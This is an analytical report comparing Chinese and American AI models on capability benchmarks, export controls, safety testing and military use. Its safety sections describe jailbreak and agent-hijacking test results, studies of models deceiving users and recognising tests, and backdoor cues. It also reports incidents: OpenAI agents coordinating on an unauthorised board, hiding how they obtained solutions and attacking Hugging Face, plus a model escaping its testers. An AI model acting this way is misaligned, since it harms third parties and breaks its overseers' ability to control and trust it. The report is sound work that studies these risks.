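The nine-month figure is a forecast. Tom's Hardware starts from a September estimate of three to six months by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and expects tighter limits on chips and distillation to widen the gap. The article also treats Epoch's figure of six to seven months as a gap in general intelligence, though Epoch was measuring cyber skills. The best American model now leads the best Chinese one by 18 points on the Intelligence Index (65 to 47), double the nine-point gap in June, but Artificial Analysis has changed the index's tests since then.

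### How CAISI reached eight months

CAISI's nine benchmarks cover cyberattacks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine them, it borrowed item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who take exams of varying difficulty. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the model's chance of solving the task is

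*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI computes the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 200 points higher has odds of 3 to 1 and solves it 75% of the time. On an easier task that the first model solves 90% of the time, the same 200 points add only about six percentage points.

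CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving. CAISI also drew trend lines through the scores of the best American and Chinese models by release date, and the Chinese line was roughly eight months behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. CAISI gives a margin of error for each model's score but not for the lag.

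DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three mathematics contests, but its single ability score was still 199 points lower. CAISI gives the five subjects equal weight, and cyberattacks and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each, so each of these two tests counts three times as much as one mathematics contest. DeepSeek got its three lowest scores on these two tests and PortBench, a test of translating software from one programming language to another, and the three together make up about half of the weight. The weighting is defensible because the mathematics contests can no longer separate the leading models. All four models that CAISI listed scored at least 90% on them.

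PortBench is CAISI's own private test, and the abstract puzzles come from a set that only a few outsiders have seen. Keeping the questions private stops developers from training their models on them. But critics can fairly object that nobody else can check the results, especially as CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, also writes the export controls that a large American lead would seem to justify. CAISI did choose its benchmarks before it had the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one public test to check that it was running the model properly.

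Although CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, it could still have selected ones on which Chinese models do badly, because it already had a good idea where they were weak. When it tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model slightly outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics contest but scored only 40% on a hacking benchmark where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. The LessWrong analysis is better evidence that Chinese models are behind, because its authors have no connection with the Commerce Department. It found a lag of eight to ten months on eight private benchmarks, which include the same abstract puzzles but also research mathematics and long software tasks.

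CAISI's cost comparison is easier to criticise. It excluded American models that did significantly worse on public tests or charged much more per unit of text, which left only the small GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek was cheaper than that model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Horowitz, one of the CFR contributors, says DeepSeek is at least four times cheaper than its American competitors, and a customer replacing an expensive model would probably see a saving closer to his figure. CAISI can reply that a fair comparison needs models of similar ability, and DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini were only 51 points apart. But it counted only tasks that both models solved, which omits the cost of failed attempts. These criticisms do not affect the eight-month estimate.

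### Why other tests give shorter lags

The largest difference in the LessWrong analysis is between public tests, where the lag is four to six months, and private tests, where it is eight to ten. The authors suspect that open-weight developers train more heavily on the kinds of questions in public benchmarks, or fail to remove the benchmark questions from their training data. They guess that the gap is even larger in ordinary work, because big American companies have more business customers and learn from what those customers do.

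Measurement error may explain some of the gap. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, which can make the models perform slightly worse. OpenAI had access to some of the research mathematics problems, which may have raised the American scores. Closed models also tend to get more attempts, so they are more likely to reach a new score first by luck. The authors let an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, decide which results to count, and overruled it in several cases. The first three problems would probably exaggerate the gap, but the effect of the fourth is unclear.

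Epoch and the LessWrong analysis also compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is different from comparing Chinese models with American ones. OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. So far the distinction has made little difference to the results. When the LessWrong analysis left out every open-weight model made outside China, its results since July 2024 were almost the same.

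Cyber tests are harder to compare because each tester uses different tasks. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, then four months old, on narrow tasks. In longer attacks on simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was seven months old. Earlier models had lagged by six to ten months. The institute warned that defenders now have less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest American models.

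The joint test of Kimi K3 shows that a model can rank near the top overall and still be far behind in one skill. In one task, the models attacked a simulated corporate network of about twenty machines, which would take a human expert around twenty hours to break into fully. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In another task, which used 41 flaws in Chrome's software, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for twenty of the flaws on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to compare what the models are capable of, so an ordinary customer would get less from the American ones than these results suggest.

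It is hard to tell whether the gap is growing. The LessWrong analysis found it smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and larger since. Epoch put the average gap at three months for the period up to October 2025, and later at four. Bloomberg's percentages and UK AISI's cyber results showed the gap narrowing. New models come out every few weeks, so an estimate made just after a Chinese release will look better for China than one made just after an American release.

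### Models that outsiders cannot test

Epoch warns that its estimate of the lag may be too low because American companies do not always release their best models, for safety or commercial reasons. CAISI's trend lines also include only publicly released models. OpenAI was already running GPT-6.1 Astra internally when it shelved the model before its planned October release. If an American developer tests a finished model for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese developer releases a comparable model as soon as it is trained, a four-month gap between the releases means the Chinese model finished training eight months later.

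Chinese companies have started to hold models back too. Alibaba, for example, has not released the weights of its newest Qwen model. Tests of open-weight models may therefore begin to exaggerate how far behind Chinese developers are. A large hidden Chinese lead is still unlikely, because it would require a lot of compute, and Chinese companies say they have too little.

Which gap matters depends on the threat. Criminals need a model that anyone can download, while a decisive strategic advantage would come from a company's strongest internal model, particularly if the company used it to design the next one. Chris McGuire, another CFR contributor, thinks the gap may already be widening because American companies use AI to speed up their own research.

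### Chips and memory

Qian says the main limit on Chinese developers is the supply of advanced chips and memory. In a comparison by Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2,000 trillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 35,000 to 50,000 trillion. The Huawei chip has half the memory and moves data to and from it about a fifth as fast, which matters because a model's weights have to pass through the processor repeatedly. China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if it can manufacture enough.

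Chinese developers have followed closely despite having less compute. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 10^25 calculations to train V4 Pro and OpenAI about 6.6 × 10^25 to train GPT-5, though it labels the second figure speculative. If both are roughly right, DeepSeek reached GPT-5's level eight months later with about a seventh of the computation. Training methods improve quickly and soon spread, so a chip shortage may do more to delay a given level of ability than to prevent it. The shortage has a more visible effect on serving customers. DeepSeek admitted at launch that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most of them.

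This makes China's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips surprising. China is more likely to be protecting Huawei than showing restraint, since DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on Huawei's chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction. The pro-China LessWrong post counted the refusal as a sign of restraint. US rules rate a chip's performance by multiplying its speed by the length of the numbers it works with. On that measure the H200 scores about 16,000, twice the roughly 8,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT. China is giving up compute now in return for a domestic industry that Washington could not cut off later.

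### Export controls, rented chips and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, partly to keep them from the PLA. Until recently a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules.

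The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changes this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set limit of computing power. That limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if the data centre changes how it uses them, and operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences unless the buyer is American.

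By a rough calculation, training a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro on 750 H100s would take six months to a year. A company could rent smaller numbers of chips in several unconnected data centres, but training one model across them would be difficult. The rule may also face a legal challenge. The department had asked Congress for a law giving it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power.

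Zhipu has reportedly delayed a release because it lost access to chips, and data centres in the region now have spare capacity. Nvidia may have contributed to this. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that earlier in November, Nvidia told operators to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies. Any effect on the models will take months to see.

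Smuggling is harder to measure. American officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips. They may be right. DeepSeek did not name the chips in its V4 paper, although it had in an earlier one, but that omission is weak evidence, and CFR's contributors add no proof. A White House official also accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). The Chinese government disputes this, and Moonshot has not responded. In the most prominent criminal case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with helping to send Nvidia chips to China, and he pleaded not guilty.

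McGuire concludes that export controls produced the American lead and that closing the loopholes would extend it to years. Lea, by contrast, thinks DeepSeek's progress casts doubt on whether American supremacy can last. Neither can show how Chinese models would have developed without the controls. If the smuggling allegations are true, the present gap reflects controls that were partly evaded, and is little guide to what strict ones would do. McGuire's "years" is still a guess, because stricter controls would also give Chinese customers more reason to buy from Huawei.

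### Distillation

The US government has accused half a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have made similar accusations. CFR reports that Anthropic's allegation involves more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The Chinese government calls the accusations unfounded, and several of the companies deny them.

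Distillation is common and often legitimate. The dispute is about permission, and the two governments have not agreed on how to decide what is improper or how to examine the evidence. Even if the numbers are accurate, they do not measure how much the Chinese models gained. McGuire says DeepSeek saved hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but gives no calculation. He also credits its engineers with real advances, including a design that handles very long texts at a fraction of the previous version's cost.

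A developer that relies on distillation will find it easier to follow than to overtake, because it needs a stronger model to copy and cannot copy one that its owner has not released. American companies now hide more of their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training, and Anthropic described further defences in October. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with these measures. If its next models fall further behind while its chip supply stays the same, that would be better evidence of how much distillation helped than any count of fake accounts.

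### Talent, electricity and data

Qian thinks China's engineers, power stations and data will not matter much in the near future, though people who expect China to catch up often point to them.

On talent, Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 still did. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. These figures are evidence against the claim that researchers are returning to China in large numbers, but they are less relevant to people who never left, including many of DeepSeek's researchers. DeepSeek's small staff also makes its results more impressive.

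China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that China generates less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of the supply. Neither point is very strong, because a data centre needs spare power where it is built, not a high national average. A stronger objection is that electricity is useless for AI without chips. Cheap power lets China run less efficient chips, but it cannot replace the advanced ones China lacks.

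Chinese developers cannot easily use the state's enormous store of surveillance data to make better models. Models first learn from huge quantities of text, most of it from the same internet that American companies use. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and apps such as WeChat block outside companies from collecting what their users write. Developers then train the models further on specialised tasks, and Chinese companies still buy much of the material for this stage. Qian quotes an estimate that this later training will use 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024.

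### Leading in factories while trailing in models

Scott Alexander suggests that China is most likely to dominate the application of AI, which would not require it to catch up in models. A factory robot has to do a limited job reliably and cheaply. Once a model is good enough for that job, a better one released eight months earlier in California adds little, and the pace of adoption depends on who can build and install the machines. A commenter on the LessWrong analysis makes the same point about programming, where an older open-weight model can be adequate for an experienced developer who checks the code. Horowitz calls the competition to apply AI the adoption race and considers it the most important one between the United States and China.

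Chinese companies are ahead in putting humanoid robots to commercial use, although American firms made many of the biggest technical advances. China has about an 80% share of several essential robot parts, including rare-earth magnets and the assemblies that move a robot's joints, according to experts cited by The Straits Times. Chinese restrictions on magnet exports have already affected Tesla's Optimus robot. The United States restricts imports of Chinese humanoid robots.

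A lead in selling robots does not prove that the robots do much useful work. If their main weakness turns out to be poor judgement in unfamiliar situations, better models would matter again and the American lead in models would extend to factories. Downloads are similarly weak evidence of adoption. Chinese models have more total downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but the numbers vary widely between models. Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as OpenAI's open-weight model had in its own.

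## Safety tests and incidents: are Chinese models more dangerous in themselves?

The more people run a model, the more its safety matters, even if better models exist. Testers have checked whether Chinese models help with harmful requests, whether outsiders can take control of them, and whether they deceive their users.

### Harmful requests, hijacking and censorship

In September 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) against four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Its safety findings were:

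- **Harmful requests:** A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- **Hijacking:** An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.
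- **Political content:** The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many CCP narratives that CAISI considers inaccurate and misleading.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers to harmful requests in 95 to 100% of tests with public jailbreaks, while the American models did so in 5 to 12%. That gap is too large to blame on an unlucky choice of questions. The hijacking result, a twelvefold difference, is harder to interpret because it could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%.

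In CAISI's announcement, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But the tests covered only three models from one company, too few to support that claim about all foreign AI, and CAISI's later tests of other Chinese models had less one-sided results.

CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the CCP's talking points, much like R1-0528's, but in English they agreed with only 7%. Censorship was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since September, so these percentages are not comparable with its earlier scores. The difference between languages suggests Moonshot was mainly satisfying Chinese censors. This matters a lot for people in China, who may come to rely on such models for information, but much less for an American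 company that uses one to write code.

The test also covers only one government's talking points. According to the pro-China LessWrong post, American models reliably present both sides when asked whether Israel has committed genocide against the Palestinians, and many people on each side find this close to propaganda.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most useful update, because it repeats several of the DeepSeek tests on a newer model from another Chinese company. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and used whichever worked best against each model. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept developing new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

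GLM-5.2's safeguards against harmful requests were more uneven. It refused most of thirty clearly malicious requests, such as requests for help with sabotage, and a public jailbreak made little difference. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks.

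The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a starker result from SaferAI, a non-profit that tests models. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. This probably does not contradict CAISI's result. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse requests that openly state a bad purpose but comply with dangerous ones that look like ordinary technical work. SaferAI's result is more worrying for practical misuse, because a criminal can easily leave out the purpose. But a model that refuses nearly all cyber requests is less useful to the people who defend computer networks.

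American models can be hijacked. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once, but succeeded far more often against some than others, and more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the hardest targets tended to work on easier ones, but not vice versa.

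DeepSeek's R1-0528 was easy to hijack in 2025, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack in 2026, even though both developers are Chinese companies under the same laws. The model's age and its developer's effort are therefore more likely explanations for the hijacking results than nationality. The biology results did divide by nationality, since every Chinese model in CAISI's tests answered more than the American ones.

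### How much comes from open weights

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, but tested the closed American models with the protections that the public gets, which can include separate programs that screen requests on dangerous subjects. Part of the measured gap therefore comes from comparing a bare model with a complete service. CAISI warns that its results might not apply to Z.ai's own hosted service, which might have done better.

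This was the right test for judging the danger of an open-weight model, because people download the bare model. It is a less fair measure of how carefully Chinese engineers work, since an American developer that published its weights would lose the same outer layer of protection.

Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can also remove its built-in safeguards, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. And a developer cannot recall published weights. Closed models have serious weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many kinds of request. But xAI and Google can repair their models and close the accounts of people who abuse them.

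None of this depends on where the developer is. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Muse Glimmer are open-weight models, and neither company could take them back. If Z.ai stopped publishing weights, its next model would be harder to misuse. But open weights and Chinese origin are closely connected at the moment. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks until Kimi K3 beat it a month later, so a criminal looking for the strongest model that nobody can switch off would have chosen a Chinese one.

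Defenders use the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. He is probably right about hospitals, which struggle to install even routine updates. Other companies have started to sell or give away protections for open-weight models, including a small model from the French company Mistral that screens text and images. These protections help businesses prevent unwanted chatbot output, but criminals would not install them.

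### Does censorship teach models to deceive?

A more speculative worry is that censorship makes a model better at lying, a skill that a misaligned model could later use to hide its own aims. Chinese developers have to train their models to avoid or distort certain subjects, and this training may reward lying. The pro-China LessWrong post reports finding no good evidence for this argument, which came up when Claude and Gemini were used to look for missing ones.

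The post cites a study in which GLM-5 had a deception rate of 14.5%, the lowest of the open models compared. The only American models among them were two versions of gpt-oss, which scored 46.8% and 58.7%. The figures probably come from *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), in which eleven models scored between 14.45% and 72.72%. If so, they reflect more than lying, because the study scores both models' answers and their reasoning in invented scenarios covering seven categories of risky behaviour. It also found large improvements from one generation of a model to the next. OpenAI released gpt-oss about six months before Z.ai released GLM-5, so the difference may reflect age as much as origin.

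The post's other example is LieCraft, a game in which players have hidden roles and some benefit from deceiving the rest. Claude 3.7 was the best deceiver, followed by GPT-4o, and the best Chinese model, Qwen 2.5, came third. LieCraft measures how well a model can deceive when deception helps it win, whereas the theory about misalignment also depends on how readily a model deceives without being asked. More capable models should also do better at such games, and the models tested are now old. The result is mild evidence against the idea that censorship makes models especially good at deceiving.

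Several newer studies measure readiness. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) put four AI agents in a Minecraft world with four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and an agent scores 2 points if it has a food room to itself, 1 if it shares with one other agent, and 0 if three or more agents share the room. The fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. Only one agent knows which room that is, and nobody tells it to lie.

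Each of eight models played the informed agent 49 times. The researchers counted it as deceptive if it lured others towards the death room, made false statements, or kept quiet and didn't use its knowledge to help. GLM-5.2, the only Chinese model, was deceptive in 78% of its games. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 were deceptive in all of theirs, and GPT-5.6 Terra in only 6%. The three Claude models ranged from 59% to 100% and the three GPT models from 6% to 90%, so two models from the same company could differ far more than GLM-5.2 did from the average of 73%.

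Telling all the players that one of them had the answer nearly eliminated deception in six of the eight models. Much of the deception therefore depended on the models having no reason to expect suspicion. Models may also bluff in a game because games normally allow it, so the result is weak evidence of how they would treat customers.

*AgentDecept* (2026) gave agents up to sixty turns to complete a task with software tools, then judged whether they reported the result truthfully. Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived most often, usually by claiming success on unfinished work. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rarely deceived. Claude Opus 5 did not deceive in any case the judges decided, although it had deceived the other players in all its death-room games.

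In the third study, *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a team led by Chinese researchers tested three American and four Chinese models on 720 software-engineering problems, half in Chinese and half in English. In some, the user asks for something impossible, and the model counts as deceptive if it recognises this but presents the request as achievable. In others, the user openly asks for help in misleading someone, for example by inventing test results. Without any added reward or pressure, the models were deceptive in about 50% of the first kind and 64% of the second. Rates varied widely among the American models and among the Chinese ones. The second kind tests whether a model refuses a dishonest user, so it is closer to a test of harmful requests than to a test of scheming.

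Two studies do find some DeepSeek models more deceptive than other models. In *DecepEval* (2026), both DeepSeek models tested had deception rates above 70% on tool-use tasks, whichever temptation the researchers added. The other seven models' rates varied more with the circumstances. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) recorded deception in 52 to 64% of DeepSeek R1's responses, against 8 to 15% for a model it calls OSS, apparently gpt-oss. However, the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved much like OSS and gave too few deceptive answers to analyse.

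| Study | What it counts | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (probable source) | Seven kinds of risky behaviour | GLM-5: 14.5% | gpt-oss: 46.8% and 58.7% |
| Casey and colleagues | Hiding or misusing private knowledge in a game | GLM-5.2: 78% | 6% to 100% |
| *AgentDecept* | False reports about a task | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: low | Gemini 3.1 Pro highest, Claude Opus 5 none |
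| Liu and colleagues | False promises, and help with a user's deception | Wide range | Wide range |
| *DecepEval* | Deception in tool-use tasks | Two DeepSeek models: over 70% | Varied with the temptation |
| *Confidently Deceptive* | Deceptive responses | DeepSeek R1: 52% to 64%; V4.1 Flash: low | Apparently gpt-oss: 8% to 15% |

The first and last rows both compare open-weight models, so the difference between a bare model and a protected service doesn't affect either comparison. OpenAI's model does much worse than one Chinese model in the first row and much better than another in the last, so someone could cite a respectable study to argue that either country's models are more deceptive.

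The change within DeepSeek is more informative. The company had to satisfy Chinese censors when it released R1 in January 2025 and still had to in 2026, yet deception was common in R1 and almost absent from V4.1 Flash in the same study. Censorship may make a model more deceptive, but it does not seem to be the main cause.

A reader of the LessWrong post suggested that Chinese models might not be lying, because they repeat the views their developers trained into them. The post's author replied with an audit of DeepSeek, which found that politically sensitive content often appeared in the model's internal reasoning but not in its final answer. The author still regarded this as censorship rather than deception, and compared it to an American model withholding instructions for making methamphetamine.

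The comparison works when a model openly refuses to answer. But the author also reported that DeepSeek, when asked about the Tiananmen protests, first claims to have no "verified" information and only declines to discuss them if the user persists. If the facts are in its reasoning, the first answer is false. The theory also requires that a model trained to say such things about Tiananmen becomes less honest about unrelated matters, such as whether it has finished a piece of software. None of these studies tests that. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, one with political censorship and one without, and compare them on unrelated work. An easier test would be to check whether a model like Kimi K2 Thinking is less honest about ordinary tasks in Chinese, where its censorship is strong, than in English.

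Tests can also miss deceptive behaviour in models from any country. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for such behaviour, examined GPT-5 before its release. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed in 14% of samples that it recognised a test of its alignment. Apollo therefore could not rule out that the model behaves better in tests than in real use, although within individual scenarios it found no consistent relation between this awareness and honesty. A developer could also deliberately train a model to misbehave only after a rare cue, which is one of the fears in Congress about Chinese models. People who have the weights can run as many tests as they like, but they would not know which cue to try.

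One advantage of open weights is that outsiders can try to correct a model's dishonesty without the developer's help. Casey and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B while it played the death-room game, and its rate of deception fell to zero. Extra training on the same model reduced the rate to 6%. But success in one game with a fairly small model falls far short of making a frontier model honest.

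### What developers publish about safety

American developers publish more safety test results. OpenAI included Apollo's results in GPT-5's system card, a document released with a model that describes its abilities and risks. CAISI found no results from Z.ai on GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, its resistance to hijacking or its safeguards. The Next Web reports that Z.ai also published no safety framework for the model and did not answer questions from TechCrunch. This is a weakness because a hospital or company choosing a model has to rely on outside tests, which may appear weeks after the release or never.

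Releasing a model's weights does not justify publishing so little about its risks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another open model, includes the developer's own assessment of the risks from biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The developer rated the model's effect as "Limited" in all four areas and compared it with twelve other open models, most of them Chinese. It used Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss to grade some of the answers. The developer has an interest in a reassuring result, but outsiders can at least examine the method and repeat the tests.

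The LessWrong author sees no compelling evidence that Chinese developers' lesser care has made their models more harmful in practice. The author could find no Chinese model with psychological effects as widespread as those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for flattering its users. That may be partly because English-speaking researchers and journalists pay more attention to ChatGPT's users than to those of Chinese chatbots. Publication also does not guarantee safe conduct, since the worst known incidents of 2026 happened at companies that publish a great deal.

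### Incidents, and who reports them

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few of them, and Claude did most of the work with little human direction. If Anthropic's attribution is right, the danger came from a Chinese state-sponsored group using an American model. Tests of Chinese models would not have revealed this danger, nor would a ban on those models have prevented the attacks.

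The case also shows how much open weights matter. Anthropic could see what the group was doing on its servers and close the accounts, though only after some of the attacks had succeeded. If the group had run GLM-5.2 on its own computers, no developer could have noticed. GLM-5.2 did not exist then, and the group presumably chose Claude because it was better than the alternatives. As open-weight models improve, a state that wants to keep its operations secret has less reason to use a model that an American company can monitor.

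The incidents of 2026 were different because they involved no human attacker. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI agents, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test of the agents' cyber abilities. It found that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Casey and colleagues note that some also tested ways to hide how they had obtained their solutions. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to discover how the test scored them. Their apparent aim was trivial, but they attacked a real company to achieve it. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests that Anthropic or its partners had set up wrongly.

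No Chinese developer has announced anything comparable. The nearest case is Kimi K3's escape from its British testers. The lack of announcements doesn't show that Chinese agents behave better. American companies have disclosed incidents partly because a victim spoke up first and California has a reporting law, which left them little choice. A Chinese company faces less pressure to disclose, and could embarrass the government by admitting that it had lost control of an AI agent.

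The lack of disclosed Chinese incidents proves little about how many occurred, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose developers in each country had eight serious incidents, and each incident had a 50% chance of being disclosed if the developer was American and a 5% chance if it was Chinese. Outsiders would expect to hear of about four American incidents, and there would be about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of hearing of no Chinese ones. The public record would then look much as it does now, even though both countries had the same number of incidents.

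There are also two reasons to think Chinese developers really have had fewer incidents. An agent has to be good at hacking to break into a well-defended company, and the best Chinese models are still months behind in that skill. Chinese developers also have less compute, so they probably run fewer agents at once, and a swarm of 1,200 agents would be a large expense for most of them. Neither reason involves better alignment, and the advantage would disappear as their models improved. If a developer then published the weights of an agent that behaved like OpenAI's, such incidents could begin on any customer's machines, where neither the developer nor a government tester would be watching.

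## Military use on record in China and the United States

How armies actually use AI is easier to establish for the United States than for China. American forces used a frontier model in two operations in early 2026, and journalists and officers have described both. The PLA has not fought a war since 1979, and most public evidence about its AI comes from doctrine, research papers and procurement notices.

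### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers divide modernisation into mechanisation (advanced machinery), informatisation (networks and data) and "intelligentisation" (AI and other new technologies). The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is pursuing the last two together. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul write in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) that the PLA hopes to collect vast amounts of data and analyse them with AI, so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues write in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that intelligentisation is a top priority of Xi Jinping. The PLA's most ambitious goal is to match or exceed American military power by mid-century.

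PLA doctrine explains why data matter so much. In "system destruction warfare", an army paralyses its enemy by striking the communications, sensors and command posts that hold the enemy's forces together. "Multi-domain precision warfare" adds AI to find the weak points in that system. For example, if a fleet relied on one satellite and a few aircraft to aim its missiles, an attacker who noticed this in time could make the missiles useless by striking the satellite and aircraft instead of the ships.

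Little of this is unique to China. The American armed forces also want to shorten the time between seeing something and acting on it. But Probasco and colleagues identify one unusual motive, which is that the PLA's leaders distrust their own officers' judgement and hope to compensate with decision support systems, software that gathers information and recommends actions. This could make mistakes more likely, because an officer who needs such a system may also be worse at recognising its bad advice.

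### What the PLA asks companies for

Probasco and colleagues, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They read a large share of them closely, looking for uses in command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. The requests included:

- **Command:** a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over more than 200 miles.
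- **Naval warfare:** AI to recognise submarines from sonar data, an area where the United States has a large advantage.
- **Space:** algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit and orientation.
- **Forecasting:** tools that predict social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data.
- **Deception:** a library of fake video, audio and images, with source material in at least ten languages, and portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet.

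The last item is a reminder that some of the PLA's AI is for use on people inside China.

None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting and expected many of the projects to fail. The CSET team could not tell which requests led to working products. In the requests about space, the Chinese word for "target" may only mean an object that software should detect. The documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so outsiders who want to check a quotation have to ask its authors.

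An earlier CSET study comes closer to showing actual use because it covers contracts that companies won, though a contract does not prove that soldiers use the product. Nearly three-quarters of the study's 338 suppliers reported no state ownership, and these firms won 764 contracts, more than any other group. The PLA therefore buys from ordinary technology companies as well as state arms makers, as the Pentagon does.

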